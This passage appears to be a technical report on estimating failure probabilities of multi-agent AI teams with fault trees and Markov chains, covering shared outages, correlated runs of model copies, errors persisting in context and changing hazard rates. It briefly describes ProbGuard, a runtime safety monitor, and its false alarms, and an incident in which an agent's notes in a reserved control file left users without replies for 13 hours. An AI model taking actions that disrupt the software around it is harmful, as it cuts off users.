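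On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all down at overlapping times. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure issue, and SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected, which shows that other companies relied on the same site. However, no public information confirmed a common cause. Notebookcheck adds that many reports pointed to a Microsoft data centre region, although Microsoft's incident record had no entry for it that day.

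The company can't estimate a probability from one such day, and older records may no longer apply. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* describes an analysis in which Ookla counted the days when one of four AI apps drew more than ten times its usual number of user problem reports. Ookla found six in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude. User reports are a rough measure because they also rise with sudden publicity, but the increase is a good reason to re-estimate M and B every few months and to give the tree a shared cause for both.

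### Stores that agents both read and write

Averaging over the starting time works for the test server because the workers don't affect when it crashes. It fails for the build cache because the workers' mistakes determine when the cache is corrupted. If a bad file first enters the cache at step 20, then some worker made a mistake at step 20 and no worker had stored a bad file before. Fixing the time of the corruption therefore changes the probabilities for the workers, and they are no longer independent. The cache also affects the workers, so the solver has to keep them all in one chain.

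The size of that chain depends on how much detail the analyst records about the cache. With one yes-or-no state for the cache, merging the modules with 500 and 200 states gives a chain of up to 200,000 states. If the analyst tracks ten files that can each be good or bad, the cache has 1,024 states and the chain can have more than 100 million.

*When Errors Become Narratives* describes two incidents involving shared stores that an analyst could easily miss. In the first, a safety switch had cut off the main model service, and daytime jobs then used up the fallback provider's free quota, so the evening job failed on two consecutive days. A quota works like a shared file to which every call writes, so the analyst can't treat its exhaustion as a random outage. In the second, an agent saved "task complete" notes in a file whose name the surrounding software reserved for control messages. The notes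 switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code. Another component removed that code before delivery, so users received no replies for 13 hours. These incidents show that such links exist, but not how often they cause failures.

Changing the system is often easier than solving the merged model. The company could give each worker its own build cache, which removes the dependency. It could also let only one agent write to the store. The solver can then solve that agent's chain first, including when the agent stores a bad file and whether it fails, and average the other agents' results over those outcomes.

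### Counting combinations of causes

Suppose the inventory leaves 20 independent shared causes that are fixed before the run, each present with probability 1%. The 1% figure is roughly right for a model service, given the uptime figures above. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations of present and absent causes, and solving all of them at one second each would take about 12 days.

Most of these combinations almost never occur, so the analyst can solve those with few causes present and bound the rest by assuming first that they never lead to failure and then that they always do. Storm bounds unexplored states the same way.

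| Most causes present at once | Solves | Probability left out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.2% |
| 1 | 21 | 1.7% |
| 2 | 211 | 0.10% |
| 3 | 1,351 | 0.004% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0 |

Allowing at most two causes leaves 211 combinations, of which one has no causes, 20 have one and 190 have two. The bounds then differ by 0.1 percentage points. If the solved combinations contribute 4.3% to the failure probability, the true value is between 4.3% and 4.4%. This is precise enough for the bug-fixing team but far too imprecise for a system that should fail only once in 100,000 runs.

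The solver often needs fewer runs than you would expect from the table, because it only has to solve a module once for each combination of the causes that affect it. If three of the 20 causes affect a module, the module has at most eight different answers, which the solver can store and reuse.

The method depends on the causes being rare. If each had a probability of 5%, the same 211 solves would leave out 7.5% of the total probability, and reducing this below 0.1% would take 21,700 solves. A single frequent cause is easier to handle. If one of the 20 is present in 30% of runs, the analyst can solve every case both with and without it, and limit only how many of the other 19 are present at once. This takes 382 solves and leaves out 0.09%.

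Causes that begin during the run take more computation, because each can start at any of 50 steps. If all 20 causes were of this type, there would be 1,000 cases with one cause and 475,000 with two. Keeping the few most important causes as states in the chain would then be more practical.

The 0.1% figure is also correct only if the causes are independent. If a cloud region that supports three of the services fails in 0.5% of runs, three causes occur together at least that often, and the probability left out is at least five times the table's figure. The analyst should list the cloud region as a separate cause, with the three services failing whenever it does. A region failure then counts as one cause, so it stays among the combinations solved.

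## Checking whether agents are interchangeable

When agents share something they all write to, like the bug-fixing team's build cache, the solver has to keep them in one module. Suppose the company replaces its three workers with 50, and each worker can be on track, off track or failed. The team then has 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) combinations of states, too many for any computer to store. If the workers are interchangeable, the solver only has to count how many are in each state, which leaves 1,326 combinations.

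Two agents are interchangeable if swapping them leaves every rate and every gate in the tree unchanged. They don't have to be independent, so two copies of one model can be interchangeable even if they make the same mistakes on the same tasks.

### The swap test

The analyst first swaps the names of two agents everywhere in the drawing and compares the result with the original. In the team's tree, swapping W1 and W2 changes nothing, because both feed the same voting gate and have the same arrows from the model service and from D. Swapping W1 with the reviewer, R, does change the tree, because R feeds the top OR gate directly. If swapping agents 1 and 2 leaves the tree unchanged, and so does swapping agents 2 and 3, then swapping agents 1 and 3 must too. The analyst can therefore check fifty workers with 49 swaps instead of testing all 1,225 pairs.

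Storm finds such symmetries automatically, as Hensel and colleagues describe, but it can only compare the rates that the analyst entered. The analyst needs the run logs to check whether the real rates are equal. In the earlier example, two workers each got 100 of 1,000 bugs wrong, and both failed on the same 60, so each failed alone on 40. The 60 joint failures show that the workers are dependent, and the even split of the other 80 suggests that they are interchangeable. A split of 55 to 25 would be strong evidence that they are not, but 49 to 31 could easily be chance. The analyst should also compare the workers separately with D present and absent, because equal averages can hide different rates.

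The agents in the handoff experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues fail this test. They were two copies of Mistral Small 24B with different jobs, and one received the other's output. They failed together on 2,177 tasks, but their published rates imply that the first failed alone on about 190 tasks and the second alone on about 50.

### Counting agents instead of naming them

If each of n workers can be in one of three local states, a merged state consists of the number of workers in each local state. There are (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 merged states.

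| Workers | States if the solver tracks each worker | States if it only counts them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 66 |
| 50 | about 7 × 10²³ | 1,326 |

The solver adds up the rates of the workers it has merged. If 40 workers are on track and each goes off track at a rate of 0.01 per step, the chain moves to "39 on track" at a rate of 0.4 per step. The result is still exact, because the team's future doesn't depend on which worker went off track.

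Independent workers don't need this method, since the analyst can solve one worker and apply the voting formula. Counting helps most when the workers affect each other. Suppose the three workers share a build cache, and each makes an uncorrected mistake at a rate of 0.002 per step while the cache is clean. The first mistake puts a bad file in the cache and raises the rate for the other two to 0.01. Three states are enough:

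```
[none wrong] --3 × 0.002--> [one wrong] --2 × 0.01--> [vote lost]
```

Over 50 steps, the vote fails with probability 9.9%, compared with 2.5% if each worker had its own clean cache. Although the workers are strongly dependent, the chain is very small, and the same model with 50 workers would need at most 51 states.

### Copies are alike but not independent

A shared base model makes agents easier to merge, though harder to split into modules. Copies with the same prompt, tools and task have the same failure probabilities because the same model produces their output. Repeated runs of one agent are an example, since each run is in effect another copy.

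Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed METR's records of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks, most of which the systems attempted several times. They estimated each system's success rate on a task from the time the task takes a human. If runs were independent at those rates, a system's runs on a task would all succeed or all fail in about 60% of cases. In the data, this happened in 83% of cases.

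This can happen without one run influencing another, because human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a particular system, and all the runs share the difficulty it doesn't capture.

Repeated runs of single agents show the same pattern. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. *cua-speedrun* (2026) covers five runs of GPT-6 Astra, at its low reasoning setting, on 50 desktop tasks, and *ComponentBench* (2026) includes two runs of GPT-5 mini on 278 interface tasks. *Capable but Unreliable* uses three runs of 22 models on 108 tasks, and the table shows only the most successful model, Claude 4.5 Opus. The last column gives the values expected if every run succeeded independently at the agent's overall pass rate.

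| Agent | Source | Tasks with the same result in every run | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coding agent | *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* | 73% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Astra | *cua-speedrun* | 96% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini | *ComponentBench* | 83% | 50% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | *Capable but Unreliable* | 73% | 26% |

For the small coding agent, about two-thirds of the variance in outcomes comes from differences between tasks, and the rest comes from chance within each task. Other kinds of failure can cluster by task too. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), the agent Astra Max stopped in three of its five runs on each of 4 of the 29 tasks. If it stopped at its overall rate on every task, we would expect fewer than one task with that many stops.

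These results make a majority vote much less useful. GPT-6 Astra solved 42 of its 50 tasks in all five runs, two in four runs and six in none. A single run failed 12.8% of the time. A majority of the five runs failed on only the six unsolved tasks, or 12% of the tasks. If runs had failed independently at that 12.8% rate, a majority would have failed 1.7% of the time.

Agreement between runs varies with the agent and the tasks. *ORAgentBench* (2026) reports three runs of the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the Claude Code agent software on each of 107 operations research tasks, such as scheduling problems. At least one run succeeded on 47 tasks, but all three succeeded on only 14. Agreement also looks higher than it is when there are few runs. If an agent solves a task half the time, three runs will all give the same result in a quarter of cases.

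### Treating task difficulty as the shared cause

If the copies are independent once the task is fixed, the analyst can still solve the team exactly. On a task where each copy fails with probability q, exactly k of n copies fail with probability

C(n, k) · q^k · (1 − q)^(n−k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k copies out of n. The analyst then conditions on the type of task, as with D in the team's tree. Averaging q over all tasks first would give the answer for independent copies, which in Astra's case would be the misleading 1.7%. If the copies also interact, the solver builds the merged chain once for each type, so 50 workers and five types of task need five chains of 1,326 states.

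Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, tested whether runs are correlated beyond what the task's difficulty explains. The test compared METR runs that started at about the same time, which might share an infrastructure fault, for example, with runs from different batches. The extra correlation was −0.04 in the newer data and 0.01 in the older data, and both margins of error included zero. But in simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, the test detected it at most 13% of the time, so the repeated runs on a single bug suggested earlier are still worthwhile.

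### Role prompts can change some rates and not others

In *Beyond Division of Labor*, Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of role prompts when the base model stays the same. Three copies of a model, prompted as planner, executor and reviewer, took turns working on mathematics problems. The reviewer decided when to submit an answer to an evaluator that knew the solution and gave a hint after each wrong answer. In the comparison team, all three copies had the same general prompt, and the third copy decided when to submit.

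With gemma-4-31B, the first submitted answer was equally accurate with and without roles, but teams with roles eventually corrected 22% of their wrong first answers, while teams without roles corrected 61%. The reviewer withheld approval in 75% of the later rounds where its prompt permitted it, compared with 4% for the third copy in the team without roles. When Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted an answer in every round, the correction rate rose from 20% to 61% on a subset of 400 problems. They ran that test only once and with one model.

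An analyst has to compare the agents' rates for each basic event, not just their overall accuracy. The accuracy of the first answer is measured for the whole team, so it doesn't show that the planner and the executor make mistakes equally often.

Even the three copies with the same prompt weren't interchangeable, because only the third could submit an answer. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) similarly found that an agent's pass rate in simulated business workflows depended on its position in the chain of delegation as well as its role. In the data analysis system in *PublicAgent* (2025), removing the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it often left no meaningful output. Removing the agent that writes the report usually made the output worse but didn't eliminate it. Those agents need different places in the tree, even if their error rates are the same.

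### Grouping agents into types

Most differences between agents don't rule out symmetry reduction completely, because the solver can still merge agents within each type.

| Difference between agents | Possible repair |
|---|---|
| Role prompts | Group agents by role |
| Subtasks | Group agents that do the same kind of subtask |
| Tools | Group agents that use the same tools |
| Order of use, as with fallbacks | Count the remaining fallbacks if they are identical, otherwise track each one |
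| Contexts that diverge during the run | Add local states |

With three local states per agent, a type with n agents has (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 merged states, and the analyst multiplies the figures for all the types. For example, a team of 30 programmers, 15 testers and 5 reviewers has

(31 × 32/2) × (16 × 17/2) × (6 × 7/2) = 496 × 136 × 21 = 1,416,576 states.

This is about a thousand times as many states as 50 identical agents have, but an ordinary computer can store them. If all 50 agents were different, each would be its own type with three states, and the total would return to 3⁵⁰.

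Converting the per-step probabilities to rates matters even more here than in the team's small tree, because if any number of agents could change in the same step, the 1.4 million states could have up to 2 × 10¹² transitions between them.

### Contexts that diverge

Copies of an agent with the same prompt and task soon have different contexts. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared ten runs of each task on a scale where 1 means identical. The sequence of tool calls scored 0.87, but their arguments scored only 0.69. Setting the model to always choose its most likely output doesn't fully prevent these differences. When Yang and colleagues did so, two sets of runs with identical prompts still received different first verdicts on 102 of 1,598 problems.

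*Capable but Unreliable* describes how these differences can lead to failure. In 22.5% of model-task combinations, the model succeeded in some of its three runs and failed in others. The study defined the usual path for a task as the tools that more than half of the successful runs used. Halfway through, successful and failed runs had followed this path about equally closely, and a clear gap appeared only towards the end. One call off the path raised the chance that the next would also be off it by 22.7 percentage points, from a baseline of 18.1%. A run could therefore drift away from the path without a single decisive mistake.

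This divergence doesn't break the symmetry. If worker 1 has gone off track and worker 2 hasn't, the analyst can swap their contexts along with their names without changing the team's chance of failure. The solver still only has to count how many workers are on track, off track and failed. But if an agent's chance of failure depends on finer details of its context, the model needs more local states. With s local states, n copies have C(n + s − 1, s − 1) merged states, so 50 copies have 1,326 merged states with three local states, 316,251 with five and about 12.6 billion with ten.

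## Checking how much of its past an agent's next failure depends on

The number of local states an agent needs depends on how much of its past affects its next failure. A language model reads its whole context, so any earlier sentence could matter, but one state for every possible context would be far too many. The analyst instead picks a few facts about the past, such as whether the context contains a mistake, and tests whether they are enough.

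### Long runs and long memories

A long run is easy to solve if the agent's next step depends on little of its past. For an agent with three states, the solver multiplies the three current probabilities by a 3 × 3 table of transition probabilities to get the probabilities for the next step. A 50-step run takes 50 of these products, or 450 multiplications.

Memory takes more states to model. If any step can leave a latent error in the context, the number of states depends on what the analyst thinks affects the agent's later failures.

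| What the state records | States for a 50-step run |
|---|---|
| Which of the steps left an error | 2⁵⁰, about 10¹⁵, by the last step |
| The current step and how many errors there are | 1,326 |
| The current step and whether there is an error | 101 |

After t steps there can be 0 to t errors, or t + 1 possibilities, which add up to 1,326 over steps 0 to 50. Recording only whether there is an error takes one state at the start and two after each step. A solver that works forward one step at a time needs to store only the current step's probabilities, which is at most 51 numbers if the model counts errors and two if it records only whether there is one. Storing 2⁵⁰ probabilities at eight bytes each would take about 9 petabytes.

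Some useful models fall between these. If the chance of failure stops changing once the context has three errors, the state can record whether there are zero, one, two, or at least three, which takes four states per step. If some kinds of error matter more than others, the analyst can record a yes-or-no fact for each kind. Ten such facts take up to 1,024 states per step.

### A context that is clean or corrupted

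Suppose a mistake enters a clean context with probability 0.01 per step. In each later step, the agent removes the mistake with probability 0.2, and the mistake causes a visible failure with probability 0.05. Otherwise it stays in the context. The transition matrix has a row for each current state and a column for each next state:

```
                  to clean   to corrupted   to failed
from clean          0.99         0.01          0
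from corrupted      0.20         0.75          0.05
from failed         0            0             1
```

The run starts with a clean context, so the starting probabilities are 1, 0 and 0. At each step, the new probability of a corrupted context is 0.01 times the old probability of a clean one plus 0.75 times the old probability of a corrupted one. The solver updates the other two states the same way, using their columns.

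| After step | Clean | Corrupted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.017 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.952 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.879 | 0.035 | 0.086 |

The agent fails in about 8.6% of runs. A rough hand calculation gives 10%, since about 0.5 mistakes arrive per run on average and each leads to failure with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.2) = 0.2. The exact figure is lower partly because mistakes that arrive near the end of a run have little time to cause a failure.

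The calculation is slightly different for the workers in the bug-fixing team, because a wrong patch does no harm until the worker submits it. The analyst can drop the failed state and calculate the probability that the context is still corrupted after step 50. With the same probabilities for making and removing a mistake, this is 0.01/0.21 × (1 − 0.79⁵⁰), or about 4.8%. W1, W2 and W3 need probabilities of this kind, since each stands for a mistake that the worker never corrects.

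Mistakes in this example probably lead to failure faster than they do in real agents. A mistake that causes a failure does so after four steps on average. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median gap between the mistake and its symptom was 67% of the run, or about 33 steps in a 50-step run. A chain for runs like those would need much smaller probabilities of leaving the corrupted state.

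### Building a chain from run logs

TraceToChain, a program described in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* and released in April 2026, estimates a chain from run logs and tests whether it has enough memory. It works in four stages:

1. **Cluster the steps.** The program turns each logged step into a list of features, such as the type of tool, whether the call was a retry and any error code. It groups similar steps and chooses the number of groups that separates them best. The groups become the chain's states, such as "plan", "tool call" and "retry".
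2. **Estimate the transitions.** It counts how often each state leads to each other state, to success and to failure. It adds one to every count, so that no transition gets a probability of zero, and converts the counts to probabilities.
3. **Compare two lengths of memory.** A first-order chain is an ordinary Markov chain. In a second-order chain, the next state also depends on the state before the present one. The program checks whether the second-order chain fits the logs well enough to justify its extra parameters.
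4. **Check the completion times.** It compares the number of steps that successful runs took with the number that the chain predicts. It rejects the chain if a mismatch that large would arise by chance at most 5% of the time.

The program accepts the chain only if it passes both checks, which catch different problems. In 15 sets of simulated runs from a second-order chain, the check on completion times never detected the extra memory, but the comparison in stage 3 detected it every time. Both checks accepted all 30 sets from a first-order chain.

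The main test simulated 400 runs in the style of each of seven agent frameworks. For each framework, TraceToChain built a chain from half of the runs and used it to predict the other half. All seven chains passed the completion-time check, and the predicted probability of success by any given step was always within 5.3 percentage points of the observed one.

These runs came from Markov chains with some noise added, so the test shows that the program can recover a chain when one exists, not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The program can't run the same test on raw SWE-bench and τ-bench logs until their steps have consistent features.

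Even a chain that passes may be too imprecise for a fault tree. An error of five percentage points is acceptable for an agent that succeeds half the time, but not for one that fails in 8.6% of runs. The completion-time check also uses only successful runs, so it provides little evidence about when failures happen.

Adding one to every count can also distort the estimated probabilities of rare failures. Suppose the chain has five states and the logs contain 40 visits to "tool call", none of which ended in failure. The program estimates the failure probability as 1/(40 + 7), or about 2.1% per visit, because it adds one for each of the five states and two outcomes. At that rate, an agent that made 50 tool calls would have about a 66% chance of failing. With 4,000 visits in the logs and still no failures, that chance would be 1.2%.

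Comparing memory lengths also takes a lot of data. With five states, a first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and a second-order chain has 150. The program uses the Akaike information criterion, which favours the larger model only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than the number of extra parameters, here 120. A small set of logs could easily fall short of that even if the agent's memory mattered.

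A second-order chain includes only one more past step than a first-order chain, so it can miss longer dependencies. If an agent misreads a file at step 3 and fails because of it at step 40, steps 38 and 39 may look normal. To check for longer memory, the analyst can compare the failure rate on visits to one state that follow a known mistake with the rate on visits to the same state that don't. If the rates differ, the state definition needs to include whether a mistake has occurred. Telling a 5% rate from a 1% rate reliably takes roughly 280 independent visits in each group.

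### Choosing the states by hand

*ProbGuard* builds its states from yes-or-no facts that an expert chooses. In one example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. The state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether its time away has passed the limit. The last fact gives the state a little memory. Without it, a robot that had just left would look the same as one that had been away for half an hour.

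A rule with a deadline needs more memory. To check that a car starts moving within 100 control cycles of a green light, ProbGuard adds a countdown with 103 states: one for no pending deadline, 101 for the cycles remaining and one for a violation. This multiplies the size of the model by up to 103. The number of countdown states grows linearly with the deadline, rather than doubling with each extra cycle as it would if the state recorded a separate fact for each one.

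The monitor can be useful even when its chain is rough. On household tasks, a version that warned the agent about predicted dangers cut unsafe runs from 40.6% to 14.1%, although completed tasks also fell from 59.4% to 47.7%. These results don't show that the monitor's probabilities are accurate. In separate driving tests, where the driver was not a language model, it raised an alarm on 75% of safe runs when set to act if the chance of staying safe fell below 50%.

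ProbGuard learned each chain from 30 runs. To guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the household chains' probabilities were within 10 percentage points of the true ones, it would have needed between 530 and about 100,000 runs. That guarantee would cover only errors from limited data. More runs won't help if the chosen facts leave out something that matters, a problem the study lists as a primary threat to its validity.

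### Errors left in the context

It is hard to tell from logs alone whether earlier errors cause later ones. An agent that has already made a mistake may be working on a harder task, so it would fail more often afterwards even if the mistake had no effect. Experiments avoid this problem by inserting the errors deliberately.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. They then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

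The models became less accurate as the number of planted errors rose. Larger models handled a long context better, and the largest were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. Asking the models to check their own answers didn't completely solve the problem, while removing the earlier history reduced it.

Models that reason at length before answering were an exception. An entirely wrong history barely changed the accuracy of the reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models at turn 100. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers, which may explain the difference.

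For models without this protection, the state may need to record the number of mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake with probability 0.01 per step until its first mistake and 0.05 per step afterwards. The probability of at least three mistakes in 50 steps is 14.9%, compared with 1.4% if the per-step probability stayed at 0.01. The solver still needs only four states per step, so the increase in risk adds very little computation.

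The failure models for the reasoning models still need a state for a latent error. A mistake in a running total doesn't make a model more likely to make new mistakes, but the final total will be wrong even if the model adds every later number correctly.

### How long an error lasts

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured whether a model corrects an error it carries forward. Qwen3-8B, a small model running without extended reasoning, processed a list of 400 records. For each record, it wrote a running count, added two numbers and checked whether it had seen the record's code before. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

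Shortly after step 100, Serval then changed one of the model's earlier answers to make its count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to that count in all 20 runs, usually at the next step.

The absence of any correction in 20 runs of at least 16 steps suggests that this model corrects the count with a probability below about 1% per step, at 95% confidence. The true probability could be zero. In the clean-or-corrupted example, the result depends heavily on this number:

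| Probability of removing a mistake, per step | Failure within 50 steps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 26.3% |
| 0.05 | 17.5% |
| 0.2 | 8.6% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |

The company can therefore reduce the risk by changing the context, without changing the model. But the reminders in this experiment came from a program that always had the right count. A real agent would need a reliable source for its reminders, such as a database or a test result.

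Reminders may also need repeating. In another experiment, Serval inserted irrelevant text before every message, which made the model lose count in 15 of 20 runs over 200 steps. A reminder at every step prevented all of these errors. With a single reminder after the first error, four of the 15 runs in which the model lost count recovered and stayed correct, four recovered but later failed again, one recovered only briefly, five never recovered, and one ended too soon to tell. Modelling a single reminder as a permanent repair would therefore overestimate its benefit.

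These results cover one simple task and one family of models. Keeping a running total is harder than counting by one. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, even the best model in its size range lost the correct total within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The company should plant errors in its own agents' contexts to estimate how often the agents remove them.

### Does the failure rate change during a run?

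The models so far use the same transition probabilities at every step. Real agents might fail more often as a run goes on, because their contexts fill up with errors and irrelevant text, or less often, because they do the hardest part first. Most of the evidence comes from METR's software tasks, whose length is measured by how long a human needs to complete them.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew by a fixed length. This model fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. With a constant failure rate, tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be about 0.32 times as long as those it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured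 ratio was 0.25, which is within the margin of error.

In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably falls during a task. He did so after an analysis that used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, which gives a success probability of exp(−(t/s)^k) for a task of length t, where s sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if k = 1, falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. The fitted k for the leading models was between 0.6 and 0.9.

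The value of k matters when an analyst uses results from short runs to predict long ones. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of 50-step runs, and its failures follow this curve:

| k | Failure rate | Failure within 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | falls | 14.8% |
| 1 | constant | 19.0% |
| 2 | rises | 34.4% |

Zhao showed that the success curve can't tell us how much of its past an agent's next failure depends on, because each point on the curve averages over many tasks. Suppose half of all tasks have a failure rate of 0.02 per step and the other half 0.001. The average rate falls from 0.0105 at the start to 0.0063 after 50 steps, even though the rate on each task stays the same. By then, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, and the surviving runs are mostly on easy ones. Ord had pointed out this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

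Zhao proved that the same curve can come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates, if task difficulty varies in the right way. The fitted k is only a lower limit on the k of individual tasks. In one simulation where every task had a constant failure rate, the fit gave k = 0.53, which an analyst could easily mistake for a falling rate.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same agent on the same task more than once provides the missing information, under some assumptions. If z is the difficulty of a task, one run succeeds with probability

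exp(−z(t/s)^k).

Two independent runs on that task both succeed with the square of this probability, which is

exp(−2z(t/s)^k) = exp(−z(2^(1/k)·t/s)^k).

The probability that two runs of a task both succeed equals the probability that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Since this holds for every value of z, it also holds for the average over all tasks. With a constant failure rate (k = 1), two runs should therefore both succeed at a given length as often as one run succeeds at twice that length. If one run matches that success rate at less than twice the length, k is above 1 and the failure rate rises during the run.

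In METR's older data, Zhao's estimate of 1/k for GPT-5 from runs started at different times was 0.304 (95% interval 0.124 to 0.535). The matching length was about 1.23 times as long, well short of double. The table gives the number of leading models whose whole interval for 1/k was below 1, which points to a rising rate. Zhao counted a model as leading if its fitted success rate falls to one half at a task length of at least 100 minutes of human time.

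| Runs and tasks included | Older METR data | Newer METR data |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| All pairs, only tasks with estimated human times | none could be tested | 0 of 6 |

None of the intervals in Zhao's main analyses was entirely above 1, so repeated runs provide no evidence that the failure rate falls. The evidence that it rises is mixed. In the newer data, the results for 9 of 10 models suggest a rising rate when all tasks are included, but none do when the analysis includes only tasks that METR timed people on. Restricting the tasks leaves less data and so widens the intervals, and the result may also depend on how accurately people estimated the times for the other tasks. The two releases share 155 tasks, so they aren't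 independent confirmations.

The method relies on several assumptions that the data can't verify:

- Runs on the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Otherwise, runs that fail together for some other reason can look like evidence of a rising rate. Comparing runs from different times removes only some of these causes.
- The spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks.
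- The average success curve has the particular shape that METR uses.
- METR's choice of which tasks to repeat didn't depend on difficulty in a way that distorts the comparison.

Using the result to describe what happens during a run also requires assuming that a one-hour task behaves like the first hour of a four-hour task. If long tasks are harder for agents from the beginning, the success rate can drop quickly with task length even though the failure rate stays constant within each run. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task at several lengths to tell these explanations apart.

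Serval's experiment comes closer to this because it recorded errors at each step. The model's error rate in recognising repeated codes rose from 0.0019 per step in the first half of the run to 0.011 in the second. Its error rate in the sums stayed between about 0.004 and 0.005, although the data don't rule out a moderate increase. An agent can therefore make one kind of mistake more often as a run goes on while making another at a roughly constant rate.

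Part of the rise came from the test's design, because codes that repeated after 150 or 300 records could appear only later in the run and were harder to recognise. Of the codes that repeated after 5 or 40 records, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. But it mistook new codes for old ones much more often as the run went on, once in 3,860 chances before step 200 and 39 times in 3,740 afterwards. A rate that depends on how many codes the agent has seen would fit these errors better than one that depends on its earlier mistakes.

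### What a changing rate costs the solver

A rising failure rate doesn't necessarily mean a more complicated model is needed, because two states with fixed transition probabilities can produce one. In the clean-or-corrupted example, the chance of failure per step rises from zero at the first step to about 0.18% after ten steps and levels off at 0.19%. It rises because a mistake has to enter the context before it can cause a failure.

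The table shows the cost of other kinds of dependence for one agent over 50 steps.

| What the failure rate depends on | What the solver needs |
|---|---|
| The number of the step | a different matrix for each step, but no extra states |
| Whether the context has an error | one extra state |
| How long ago the error entered | up to 50 states for a corrupted context |
| How hard the task is | one extra solve for each level of difficulty |

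When tasks vary in difficulty, the model therefore needs to condition on difficulty, even if the variation makes the average failure rate appear to fall during a run. A model that instead builds a falling rate into every run can match the average success curve but still give the wrong answer for a vote, because it treats workers on the same hard task as failing independently.

Changing the matrix at each step requires a solver that supports it. Storm-dft uses constant rates for its Markov chains, so the analyst has to divide the run into phases. The solver computes the state probabilities at the end of each phase, and these become the starting probabilities for the next phase, which has new rates. This requires one solve per phase but adds no states.

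Serval's results for repeated codes show why the phases can matter. The two measured rates, 0.0019 and 0.011, give a 400-step run a 93% chance of at least one such error, while a single rate fitted to the whole run, 0.0040, gives 80%. In the experiment, 19 of the 20 runs had at least one.

The analyst could also add the step number to the state, which makes a 50-step model about 50 times larger. This is manageable for an agent with three states, but a merged module with 200,000 states, like the one in the shared test-server example, would grow to about 10 million states.

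A team whose workers all start together needs only one clock. If each worker's failure rate depends on when its own context was last cleared, each worker needs its own clock. Three workers with 50 possible clock values each have 50³ = 125,000 combinations, or 22,100 if the workers are interchangeable. If the workers are independent, the solver can avoid these combinations by handling one worker at a time.

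In the bug-fixing team's simplified tree, the vote depends only on whether each worker has failed by step 50, not on when. If the company measures the probability of that failure in real 50-step runs, it doesn't need to know whether the failure rate rises or falls. It would need to know this to predict, without running the agents again, the result of doubling the budget to 100 steps.

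## Choosing between exact solution, bounds and simulation

In the four checks, the analyst counts the shared causes in the tree, the states the largest dynamic module needs after conditioning on those causes, the types of agent, and the local states each agent needs. The table shows which exact method to use for each count and how to tell when that method is failing.

| Number | Exact method | Sign that it is failing | What to try next |
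|---|---|---|---|
| Shared causes | Solve once for each combination of causes, or only for the likely ones | The skipped combinations leave bounds that are too far apart | Keep the most frequent causes as states, or simulate |
| States in the largest dynamic module | Build the module's Markov chain | The solver runs out of memory or time | Build part of the chain to get bounds, or simulate |
| Types of agent | Merge the agents within each type | Nearly every agent is its own type, and the agents affect each other | Solve for the best and worst agent to get bounds, or simulate |
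| Local states per agent | Use one small chain per agent | Visits to the same state have different failure rates depending on what came before | Add a state, or simulate if the chain becomes too large |

As a rough guide to the second row, a chain with 100 million states and ten transitions from each needs at least 12 GB of memory, at 12 bytes per transition. A good desktop computer can therefore handle modules with tens of millions of states.

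A solver stops with an error if it runs out of memory, but it can't detect mistakes in the tree itself. For example, the tree may treat two agents with different failure rates as identical, or an agent's states may omit something that affects its next failure. The analyst can find these mistakes only by comparing the tree with run logs. Switching to simulation doesn't remove them, because the simulation draws its histories from the same tree.

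### Solving the bug-fixing team

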